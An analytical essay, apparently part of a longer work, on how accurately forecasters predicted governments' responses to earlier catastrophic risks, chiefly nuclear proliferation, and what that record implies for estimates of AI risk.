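# How well people predicted institutional responses to earlier catastrophic risks, and what that record offers AI risk estimates

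## What a response forecast is and how it can be checked

A response forecast is a dated statement, explicit or implied, of how strongly or how fast governments, firms and the public will act to reduce a danger once they know about it. Nearly every estimate of a catastrophic risk contains one, often only implied. An epidemiologist who projects a million deaths is assuming something about whether people will stay at home, and an engineer who expects a dam to fail within ten years is assuming something about whether its owner will repair it.

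Interest in response forecasts has grown with the debate over artificial intelligence. Researchers have published widely differing probabilities that advanced AI systems will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. These probabilities include an assumption about how people will react, which can be compared with how people reacted to earlier dangers even though the probabilities cannot be checked against an event that has not happened. The earlier dangers are the spread of nuclear weapons, the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change, the Year 2000 problem (the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century) and COVID-19. In each case people at the time wrote down what they expected, and historians can see what governments and firms then did.

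### Warnings, predictions and the formula that joins them

A city may avoid flooding because it built good dikes, because it had a run of dry winters, or because the river was never as threatening as the engineers thought. The outcome alone is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone judged the danger or the response correctly. Checking a forecast means assessing the danger, the response and the outcome separately.

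Checking a forecast also requires asking whether it was a warning or a prediction. A *warning* states what will happen if nobody acts, while an *all-things-considered prediction* takes expected action into account and states what the speaker would bet on. "The dike will give way" can be either, and the engineer who says it may not have decided which. In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) point out that warnings combine, in varying proportions, claims about the facts, why they matter to the listener and what the listener should do, and that the senders' intentions vary just as much.

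The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unfair to judge warnings by what followed. *technology philosophy and faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes a passage in which he wrote that people utter a prophecy of doom in order to avert it, and that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the "alarmists" afterwards because things turned out well. That seems right for a warning. But if speakers may decide after the event whether they were making a warning or a forecast, no pessimist can ever be wrong.

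A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let *r* be the business-as-usual risk, the probability of catastrophe if effort stays at today's level. Let *q* be the probability of an adequate response, meaning one that removes most of the danger in time, and *s* the share of the risk that remains after such a response. Then the all-things-considered probability is

P = r × [(1 − q) + q × s]

An adequate response occurs with probability q and reduces r to r × s. Otherwise, with probability 1 − q, r stays the same.

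Suppose r is 60%, q is 50% and s is one sixth. The risk is then 60% without an adequate response and 10% with one. Since the two futures are equally likely, P is 35%. Someone who warns of a 60% risk and someone who bets on 35% may therefore agree on all three values. If r and s stay the same, each ten-point increase in q lowers P by five points, so P is 50% if q is 20% and 20% if q is 80%.

Working backwards from a published number is harder. If a forecaster gives P as 35% and r as 60%, a reader can recover only the product q × (1 − s), which is about 42%. That could mean a 50% chance of a response that removes five sixths of the risk, or a 42% chance of one that removes all of it. If the forecaster publishes only the 35%, it could also mean that they put the danger at 35% and expect no response. Some forecasters, such as the philosopher Toby Ord in his estimates of existential risk, say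 they have counted a response in, but readers can't tell from that alone how large a response they had in mind.

The formula is crude in two ways that matter later. It counts a partial response as no response, which makes P too high. It also treats r and q as independent, and since they may be connected, P could be too high or too low. Suppose the 60% is an average of two possibilities that the forecaster finds equally likely, one in which catastrophe is certain without action and one in which its probability is only 20%, while the average q stays at 50% and s at one sixth. If people respond more readily to the graver danger, so that q is 70% for it and 30% for the milder one, P drops to about 28%. If the graver danger is also the one that arrives quickly and out of sight, and the two values of q are swapped, P rises to about 42%. Much of the disagreement over whether history should reassure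 anyone about AI is about which of these two cases is right.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

So far q has been a fixed number, but in practice it can depend on what the forecaster publishes. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people act on an authoritative forecast and so change the outcome it predicted. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this causal influence of a prediction on its own target *performativity*. A prediction is self-defeating when this influence makes the predicted event less likely.

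Suppose the public responds in proportion to its alarm, so that q equals the probability the forecaster announces. With the numbers above, a forecast of 60% lowers the true risk to 30%, while a forecast of 10% reassures the public and raises the true risk to 55%. Both forecasts are wrong because the public responded to them.

Morgenstern thought this kind of effect made accurate prediction impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections in which polls sway voters, replied that one can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. In the example that prediction is 40%, because announcing it makes q 40% and the true risk 40%. A reader of the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explained in a comment why such a prediction usually exists. If the true number is plotted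 against the announced one and the curve has no jumps, it must somewhere cross the line on which the two are equal.

Real audiences may respond abruptly to a small change in a forecast. Suppose that nobody acts on an announced risk below 50% and everybody acts on one of 50% or more. Announcing 49% then leaves the risk at 60%, while announcing 50% cuts it to 10%, so no single announced number matches the resulting risk. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are still possible if the forecaster can randomise and learn from many rounds. In this example, a forecaster could announce 49% in four rounds out of five and 50% in the fifth. Disaster would then strike in half of all rounds, and the forecasts would look accurate to anyone who treated 49% and 50% as the same. They would also be nearly useless. Perdomo also shows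 that forecasts can match outcomes in this sense while explaining none of the variation in them.

For disasters, this means that a less accurate forecast can be more useful. The forecaster who says 40% is exactly right and leaves a 40% risk, while the one who says 60% is off by thirty points but leaves a 30% risk. A public body that issues warnings year after year cannot freely exaggerate the risk, because its audience learns. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study motivated by the case of the World Health Organization, models a trade-off between getting a proper response today and keeping the reputation needed to get one next time.

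Forecasters could publish conditional predictions, such as 60% if nothing changes and 10% after an adequate response, along with a separate probability of that response. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this for AI in particular, because estimates may differ partly because people assume different reactions by companies and governments without saying so. This is a plausible guess, but nobody can test it until forecasters publish these figures separately.

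### Sleepwalk bias

The best-known account of how people might misjudge q is Stefan Schubert's short online essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Schubert proposed that predictions tend to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster, a tendency he named *sleepwalk bias*. His examples were Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to avert revolution, predictions of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the Year 2000 problem.

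He suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to break it. Laboratory experiments offer some support for this. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2016), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, had subjects vote on rules that would change the incentives of everyone in their group. A majority voted against rules that would have helped them, because they underestimated how much the rules would change other people's behaviour. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, found that only 27.5% supported a tax-like reform that would have raised welfare, while 70% supported a design that appealed even to voters with mistaken beliefs. But the participants in these experiments were reacting to a change of rules, and experts judging how a government will respond to a threat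 may do better. The studies make Schubert's explanation credible but don't show that it applies to forecasts of catastrophe.

The other cause is that people switch between predictions and warnings. Schubert adds that they might do it on purpose, because everyone knows that some action will follow, so saying that disaster is probable alarms far more people than saying it will happen if nobody acts.

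The two causes need different corrections. If the forecaster neglected human reaction, the estimate is too high and the correction is to raise q. If the forecaster was issuing a warning, the number was r, and the listener misread it as P. If the forecaster already allowed for a reasonable response, discounting the estimate for sleepwalk bias counts that response twice.

Schubert called the bias a *pro tanto* reason for less worry, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He distinguished his claim from the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. He said that people who study existential risk may have already corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warned against using the bias as a reason to do less, because optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too.

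Readers of Schubert's essay pressed him with cases that seemed to go the other way, including the outbreak of the First World War, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, the loading of the *Titanic*'s lifeboats and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that these disasters don't show that observers expected people to avoid them, and only that expectation would be a forecasting error in the opposite direction. The First World War counts against him if people wrote in July 1914 that the diplomats would settle matters, so checking the case requires finding what they wrote. Another reader objected that Malthus had made a conditional claim about unlimited population growth, so his famous failure was a warning that later generations misread. A third doubted that the peaceful end of the Cold War was a case of people seeing a disaster and avoiding it, because there had been several close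 brushes with a nuclear launch and the outcome may have been luck. A commenter also noted that a fair test would need a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to assemble. The famous cases that follow are not such a sample.

In an addition to the essay, Schubert said real sleepwalking is more likely under five conditions. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react. The people who could act may not easily see whether it is coming, as with the financial crisis and, he suggested tentatively, artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work). The danger may be visible but not vivid enough to override nearer concerns, as with climate change. Conflict or free-riding may block joint action. Finally, the problem may turn out to be technically harder than people thought.

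He guessed that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that do not. He thought they expect about the same amount of inaction everywhere, while the real amount varies a great deal. If he is right, the average error across past cases is a poor guide to the error in a new one.

### The four stages of a response

Schubert's conditions do their damage at different points. A danger that nobody can see prevents a response from starting, while a technical obstacle may defeat one that began early and had everyone's support. It helps to divide a response into four stages:

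- *recognition*, when those who could act accept that the danger is real;
- *commitment*, when they bind themselves to act, by a law, a treaty or a budget;
- *execution*, when they do what they promised;
- *effect*, when the danger shrinks as a result.

Students of management use a similar sequence. Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman attribute many foreseeable business disasters to failures of recognition, prioritisation or mobilisation, according to West's summary of their article in *Best In Brief*. They also coined the term "predictable surprise" for a worsening problem that some people know about but leaders neglect or, in the definition given in MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, respond to too slowly to prevent severe damage. Their sequence stops at mobilisation, but a check on forecasts must also cover whether the response was sufficient, because governments can carry out a promise in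 full and find that it was too small.

A forecaster can also estimate q by multiplying the probabilities of the four stages. If each stage has an 84% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all four succeed only about half of the time. A forecaster can therefore be confident about each stage and still arrive at the q of 50% in the example. The multiplication is misleading when a danger can shrink by another route, for instance when a cheaper technology displaces the harmful one before any government has committed to anything. It also leaves out timing, since a response can pass through all four stages and still finish too late to be adequate.

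### What to ask of a past forecast, and which evidence to trust

To check a past response forecast one has to answer five questions:

1. Who forecast what, and on what date?
2. What response did the forecaster assume, whether in words or by leaving it out?
3. What response came?
4. At which stage did the forecast and the events part ways?
5. Does the response explain the gap, or had the forecaster misjudged the danger?

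The last is the hardest. If a predicted disaster did not happen, r may have been lower than people thought, the response may have worked, or everyone may have been lucky. The most useful evidence usually comes from comparing places that responded differently. If those that did little escaped as easily as those that did a lot, the danger was probably smaller than forecast. Even this comparison can mislead, because precautions in some places may have protected the others, as vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated.

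The answers can only be as reliable as the documents they are based on. The best documents are scored forecasts, in which someone gave a probability for a precise question, with a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A score for a single catastrophe is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Someone who gave the catastrophe a 35% chance also gave a 65% chance that it would not happen, so its absence hardly counts against them. Scores are more informative for forecasts of the response, since each danger raises many smaller questions, such as whether a treaty will be in force by a given year.

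Honest forecasters can get worse scores when their forecasts change the probability of the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a simple model in which extreme forecasts pull the true probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home on election day. In that model, an honest forecast of 90% lowers the event's probability from 90% to 64%, and an honest forecast of 10% raises it from 10% to about 36%.

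Governments write official planning assumptions before an event and spend money based on them, which is some reason to take them seriously. But planners often prepare for something worse than they expect, and they seldom attach a probability. A planning document is therefore good evidence of what an institution was prepared for, but weaker evidence of what its staff thought would happen.

No-policy scenarios rank lower still. These are projections, usually from a model, of what would happen if governments adopted no new measures. The modeller assumes q is zero, so a later response does not refute the scenario. These scenarios are useful for estimating r, but counting them as failed predictions would create the appearance of sleepwalk bias wherever governments responded.

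Memoirs and later interviews rank last as evidence of what people expected, below memos dated at the time, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. They can still explain why a minister hesitated or what a negotiator feared.

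## Forecasts of how many states would have nuclear weapons

Forecasters have tried since 1946 to predict which countries would build nuclear weapons, and when. American intelligence agencies did so in secret estimates, many since declassified, while scholars and politicians did so in public. Hardly anyone attached a probability, so nobody can score these forecasts strictly. But most of them include names, dates or numbers, and few states have the bomb, so the forecasts can still be compared with what happened.

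In *Predicting Proliferation*, a 2009 Brookings Institution paper, Yusuf reviewed six decades of these forecasts. He used declassified American documents and English-language literature, including work by some Australian, British, Canadian, French, German and Indian experts, but left out Soviet and Chinese experts. The US government had not released most of its post-Cold War estimates, so he relied mainly on independent experts for those years. He did not draw a sample or grade each forecast by a fixed rule. His conclusions therefore depend on which forecasts he chose to discuss, and alarming forecasts are easier to remember.

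Predicting which states will get nuclear weapons requires guessing both how many governments will want them and how hard others will try to stop them. Few forecasters separated these guesses, which makes it difficult to tell afterwards which one was wrong.

### The first Soviet bomb

In October 1946 analysts at the Central Intelligence Group, which became the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) the following year, expected the Soviet Union to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how this estimate changed. By December 1947 the analysts doubted that the bomb would come before 1953. In the summer of 1948 they settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and wrote in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was the earliest date at which a finished bomb was even "remotely possible". They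 repeated this projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb. CIA analysts gave the 1953 date again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*).

The analysts had used the American wartime project as their timetable and uranium as their main clue. The United States and Britain had taken control of the rich ore outside America, and Western governments had restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. A report of March 1948 depended heavily on the assumption that these controls were working. Evidence against that assumption came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while all of American industry made three to five tons a year. Chemists can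 use such calcium to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore for that and kept their geological figures, which came from prewar surveys. The Soviets were in fact mining poorer deposits in the Urals, of which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

The West responded to the prospect of a Soviet bomb with the ore purchases and export controls, and the analysts overestimated how well these were working. That is the reverse of sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate what people will do to avert a disaster. The analysts also underestimated how badly Stalin wanted the bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, a memorandum from October 1949, attributed the explosion to the top priority that the Soviet government had given the project.

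### Lists of the next nuclear states

From 1957 the American intelligence agencies regularly assessed which other countries might acquire nuclear weapons, in joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates. In the first, according to Yusuf, they judged that Canada, France and Sweden could make nuclear weapons within ten years using only their own resources, and that Canada was the least inclined to. They thought West Germany might be able to do so towards the end of that period, and that Japan might start a programme and pursue it slowly.

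France tested a bomb in February 1960. The estimate written later that year listed more countries as capable, including Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia and Belgium, but the agencies saw no sign that these governments wanted nuclear weapons. They expected the Europeans to hold back for as long as they trusted American promises to defend them. They also thought that China, with Soviet help, could explode a device between 1962 and 1964. China did so in October 1964, and none of the other candidates that Yusuf reports from this estimate has built a bomb since. This is one of the best forecasts in the record, and it was a response forecast in the full sense because the agencies named what would restrain governments.

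They changed their judgement about China. In 1962 they thought that a slowdown in Soviet aid and technical trouble would delay a Chinese test by as much as several years beyond 1963, and they did not warn that one might be near until July 1963. They also expected China's first bomb to contain plutonium, but it contained enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected China to have ready before 1966.

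Independent experts in these years were gloomier, and they paid less attention to what governments wanted. Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote in March 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Canada was already a counterexample. It had not built a bomb, though Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, two British writers who surveyed the field in 1962, estimated that it had been able to since 1957.

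In the most systematic study of the period, the National Planning Association, an American research body, ranked countries in 1960 by their technical and industrial strength. It found that twelve countries could produce a few plutonium weapons within five years, and named another fourteen that lacked either skilled people or money. Four of those 26 have built nuclear weapons: France, China, India and South Africa. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have also built them, but do not appear in any of the study's groups as Yusuf reports them. A measure of industrial strength could hardly have identified North Korea.

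### What Kennedy said

The best-known of these forecasts is John F. Kennedy's, which is easy to misquote. He gave his first version in a presidential campaign debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him citing indications that "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity", including China, by the end of 1964. He attached no condition to this forecast, and as a challenger he had an interest in making the situation sound bad.

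In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy in a secret memorandum that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years, and perhaps many more after that, because the cost of making them could fall to between a half and a fifth of its current level. The eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara rated China's motivation to get the bomb "high", Israel's "moderate to high", West Germany's "moderate", and the other five countries' "low" or "unclear". Only China and Israel built a bomb within the ten years. India and South Africa, both rated "low" or "unclear", did so later, so the ratings were a better guide to the first decade than to the next.

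A month later, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed". He feared that "unless we are successful" the four nuclear powers might become 10 by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also spoke of a possible world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

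Kennedy's totals include the four existing nuclear powers, and he gave them as a possibility if the talks failed. Yusuf turns them into a prediction of 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, which adds four to each total and drops the condition. Since even a historian of forecasts made this mistake, it is easy to see how Kennedy became a standard example of failed nuclear prediction, when he was mostly giving a warning.

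Kennedy was also implicitly forecasting how governments would respond, since he did not sound as though he expected the test-ban talks to succeed. He was too pessimistic. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963, less than five months later, after they gave up on banning underground tests and so no longer had to agree on how many inspections to allow. It is unclear whether this treaty is why Kennedy's numbers did not come true. France and China did not sign it, and a government that wanted the bomb could still test underground, as India did in 1974.

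### The shocks of 1964 and 1974

China's test shifted attention from rich countries to poor ones. In their January 1966 estimate, the intelligence agencies removed every developed country from the list of immediate suspects, leaving only India. They placed Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt some distance behind and judged that all three would need foreign help. Of these four countries, all but Egypt eventually built nuclear weapons.

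Beaton reacted differently to the same event. In 1962 he and Maddox had argued that the right incentives could deter countries from building nuclear weapons, citing Canada, Sweden, India and Israel as capable states that were abstaining and would continue to do so. In his 1966 book *Must the Bomb Spread?*, he suggested that eight more countries could acquire the bomb between 1975 and 1985 and that the total could reach 32 by 1995, though he allowed that arms control agreements might change this. Of the 24 newcomers that Yusuf lists from the book, Pakistan and South Africa have built nuclear weapons. Beaton was too optimistic about India and Israel in 1962 and far too pessimistic overall in 1966. The main event between the two forecasts was a single nuclear test by a country already widely suspected of developing them.

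The intelligence agencies drew the same inference after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. A year later, CIA analysts named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to follow: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. They thought the most anyone could realistically do was "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa have built nuclear weapons.

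Scholars in the late 1970s expected nuclear weapons to spread in chain reactions, with one country's bomb leading others to build their own. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains, including one from India through Pakistan and Iran to much of the Arab world and perhaps to Brazil and Argentina. Several commentators thought Japan was certain to build the bomb unless the United States renewed its security guarantee. By the early 1980s many analysts had changed their minds about Japan, Brazil and Argentina, although they expected superpower rivalry to distract the United States from its allies.

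### The forecasts against the count

The actual number of nuclear states grew slowly and then stopped. There were two at the end of 1949 and four in 1960. If we count Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, from the late 1960s and India from its 1974 test, there were six in 1970, seven or eight in 1980 and nine in 1990. South Africa then dismantled its weapons, as President de Klerk revealed in 1993, leaving eight. North Korea's test in 2006 brought the number back to nine.

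| Forecast | Number of nuclear states forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, October 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 by the end of 1964 | 5 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | at least 12 within ten years | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963, if talks failed | 10 by 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963, if talks failed | 15 or 20 by 1975 | 7 |
| Beaton, 1966 | up to 32 by 1995 | 8 |

The totals make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because every forecast started from the states that already had nuclear weapons. Kennedy's range for 1975 implied 11 to 16 new nuclear states in twelve years, and there were three. The intelligence agencies' forecasts in 1960 and 1966 were better than Kennedy's or Beaton's. This agrees with Yusuf's general finding that most projections were much too pessimistic, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence analysts. Yusuf also says that the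 two groups were about equally pessimistic after 1964, which seems right for 1975 but is hard to reconcile with the 1966 estimate.

His other main finding is that forecasters had named every state that eventually got the bomb but had misjudged when. The first half is less impressive than it sounds, because it is true of all the lists taken together, and a combined list with enough countries on it will miss few. By Yusuf's count, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers in 2009 if every country that was ever a leading suspect had gone ahead.

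Analysts also got the dates wrong. They expected the Soviet bomb about four years later than it came. In 1957 they predicted that China would test after 1967, but it tested in 1964. They expected India to test in 1967 or 1968, but it tested in 1974. The Soviet Union and China had decided to build a bomb and moved faster than outsiders thought possible, while India hesitated. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect these errors if analysts judged what a country could do and had only a rough idea of how much its government wanted a bomb.

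### Why so few built the bomb

Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, and his colleagues argue in *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) that barriers the United States built with its partners held down the number of nuclear states. These barriers include treaties, American commitments to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions for governments that try to build the bomb. If they are right, forecasters underrated this response, and sleepwalk bias is a fair description of their mistake.

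The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and may have civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. South Africa joined after giving up its bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test. So the countries that built the bomb after the first five all stayed out, joined late or left. This could mean that the treaty restrains its members. It could equally mean that governments intending to build the bomb don't sign, in which case the treaty mostly recorded decisions governments had already made. The timing gives some support to the second reading, because the intelligence agencies had stopped treating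 Sweden, West Germany and the other developed countries as immediate suspects two years before the treaty opened for signature.

American guarantees are older, so they fit the timing better. West Germany and Japan relied on them and did not build the bomb. But Britain and France built it despite having American protection, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland abstained without any formal guarantee. The neutrals may have benefited from the alliance next door, so they are not a clean test either. Yusuf takes a list of thirteen suspect states from a 1981 article, of which only Pakistan and South Africa have built the bomb. Four others on the list, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, were adversaries of Washington or its allies, so American guarantees cannot explain their restraint. More obvious causes are sanctions, war, the difficulty of building a bomb and, in Syria's case, an Israeli air strike on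 a suspected nuclear site in 2007.

Canada, West Germany, Sweden and Japan had the engineers and the money to build nuclear weapons, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for why they did not. It may be a good explanation for Libya and Egypt, since poorer countries usually needed outside help. Analysts generally believe that Israel got help from France and Pakistan from China. The Soviet bomb shows that outsiders can overestimate technical obstacles when a government makes a project its top priority.

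Some political scientists think the forecasters' main error was to assume that most governments wanted the bomb. Jacques Hymans has argued that leaders who seek it typically combine deep fear of a foreign enemy with great pride in their nation's ability to face that enemy down. Etel Solingen has stressed domestic politics, arguing that governments that stake their survival on trade and foreign investment have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear programme. Evidence about intentions was available early. Beaton and Maddox recorded the general position of ten capable countries' governments in 1962. Canada and Japan were hostile to acquiring the bomb, Sweden and Switzerland were hostile but debating it, Italy and Germany were looking for arrangements with allies, and Australia was uncertain. Beaton and Maddox described India and Israel as creating an option to build the bomb, but predicted that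 both would abstain. Of the ten countries, only India, Israel and China went on to build it.

How much the nuclear record can teach about responses depends on which of these explanations matters most. If guarantees, treaties and threats held back governments that wanted the bomb, the forecasters underestimated the probability of an adequate response. But the danger was smaller than forecast, and less of a response was needed, if most governments never much wanted it. Both explanations are probably partly right, to degrees that differ from country to country. Iraq is closer to the first case and Sweden to the second. Japan could fit either, because public hostility to nuclear weapons and the American guarantee both discouraged it from building them.

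Some of the pessimists also wanted to provoke a reaction. Kennedy was gloomier in public than McNamara was in secret, and independent experts, who published their forecasts, were gloomier than intelligence analysts, who did not. But the analysts also had better information and were more willing to ask what governments intended, which would produce the same difference. And the CIA's list of ten countries was secret, so it could not have been meant to persuade the public.

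The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied the word "proliferation" to nuclear weapons in April 1961, taking it from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by themselves. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) argues that this metaphor led experts to see the spread of the bomb as automatic, leaving out political choice, and to forget the many countries that decided against it. South Africa's announcement that it had destroyed its arsenal surprised intelligence services, which stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished. The word cannot have started the pessimism, because Healey, the National Planning Association and Kennedy in his debate with Nixon all made their forecasts in 1960, but it may well have helped to sustain it. Each test by a new nuclear power also seems to confirm the forecasts, while a country that quietly abstains produces no dramatic event to correct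 them.

### The missiles that were not there

If the forecasters exaggerated every nuclear danger, we could learn little from their lists of future nuclear states about how they judged restraint. Their estimates of Soviet missiles are a useful check on this. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the agencies predicted that it would deploy up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The actual number was four. In 1960 they expected about 700 by mid-1963, but by then the force was levelling off at around 200.

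No treaty limited Soviet missiles in 1961, and Washington's preventive efforts don't explain why there were only four. The agencies' error therefore can't have come from overlooking preventive action. They saw that the Soviet Union could build the missiles and inferred that it would, just as Healey inferred a country's future arsenal from its physical ability to build one. Interested parties may have made the error worse. The US Air Force expected 1,450 launchers between 1966 and 1971, while the CIA's own analysts usually gave lower numbers than the joint estimates.

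However, American estimates of Soviet medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe more than the United States, were too low throughout the Cold War, and analysts expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came. The missile estimates show that equating ability with intention could account for much of the overestimate in the lists of nuclear states, but they don't show how much of it this error caused.

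An exaggerated forecast can also provoke a response that makes matters worse. Yusuf thinks NSC-68, an alarming 1950 government paper on Soviet strength, was instrumental in Truman's decision to build up American forces. The Soviet threat that analysts projected gave Washington a reason to acquire far more weapons than it needed for deterrence, although it also strengthened the case for arms control.

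### Treaties and disarmament

Forecasts about the treaties themselves are a cleaner test than forecasts of the number of nuclear states, because they predicted only the institutional response. Several were too pessimistic. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued in 1961 that countries without the bomb were unlikely to accept any arrangement that seemed to make the division between haves and have-nots permanent. Nearly every country has since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is such an arrangement. In January 1966 the American agencies thought that the superpowers "may not be prepared to give nonproliferation priority over other policy objectives", but both signed the treaty two and a half years later. In 1990 Joseph Pilat and Robert Pendley feared that most developing countries might decline to renew it in 1995 unless the superpowers made significant cuts in their arsenals. The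 cuts had begun by then, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

Hopes of abolishing the weapons, or of placing them under international control, did much worse. In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which had grown out of the atomic scientists' campaign for control. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan warned that rivalry between states would put so much pressure on any system of policing that "no degree of ingenuity or technical competence" could cope, and proposed that an international authority run the dangerous plants instead. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Pelopidas mentions the failure of the plan, and of the scientists' proposal for a world government, as the obvious evidence that experts fail when they ask for dramatic change.

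Many people still thought disarmament was realistic until the mid-1960s, even as both superpowers kept building weapons. By the 1980s hardly anyone did, and most independent experts expected a relentless arms race. They too were wrong, as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles and then cut their long-range weapons in the 1990s. In 2000 the five recognised nuclear powers promised to eliminate their arsenals entirely, but none has come close.

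Forecasters thus underrated the effort to keep new countries from getting nuclear weapons, while early reformers overrated the chance that the first nuclear powers would disarm. One likely reason is that limiting the number of nuclear states suited both superpowers and required most other governments to forgo a weapon they had doubts about, while disarmament required two rivals to give up weapons they thought their safety depended on.

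### The count up to 2026

Pessimism rose again after 2003, when investigators exposed a black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A United Nations panel warned in 2004 that the treaty system might soon erode beyond repair and bring "a cascade of proliferation". In 2009, Yusuf used the record of past errors to forecast modest spread at most by 2020, and a nuclear world that might look much as it did when he wrote. He was right about the number of states, since North Korea had already tested a weapon and no other country followed.

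The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* (2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted nine nuclear states in January 2026, with 12,187 warheads, slightly fewer than a year earlier. Deployed warheads rose from 3,912 to 4,012, and North Korea's stock rose from about 50 to 60. According to Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy* (2026), a Polish report on the same findings, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, President Macron announced in March that France would add warheads, and nuclear weapons are becoming more important in the defence plans of several countries that have none. In AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said the danger was rising even though there were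 fewer weapons.

Brewer and colleagues expected some of this in 2020. They saw allies losing trust in American protection, sanctions losing force and relations between the great powers worsening, and they examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that might reconsider going without nuclear weapons. None of the three has the bomb, though six years is a short time. Their argument is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the small number of nuclear states as a base rate. In 1960 the agencies made their good forecast on the condition that American guarantees stayed credible. If those guarantees weaken, the record of the past sixty years shows how governments behaved under a condition that may no longer hold.

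## Forecasts of a treaty to protect the ozone layer

Most governments that went without nuclear weapons had doubts about the weapons, but protecting the ozone layer meant stopping companies from selling chemicals that nearly everyone found useful. Governments agreed to start before scientists had proved that the chemicals did any harm. People often cite the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, as evidence that the world can deal with a global danger. Its chief American negotiator has said that hardly anyone expected it.

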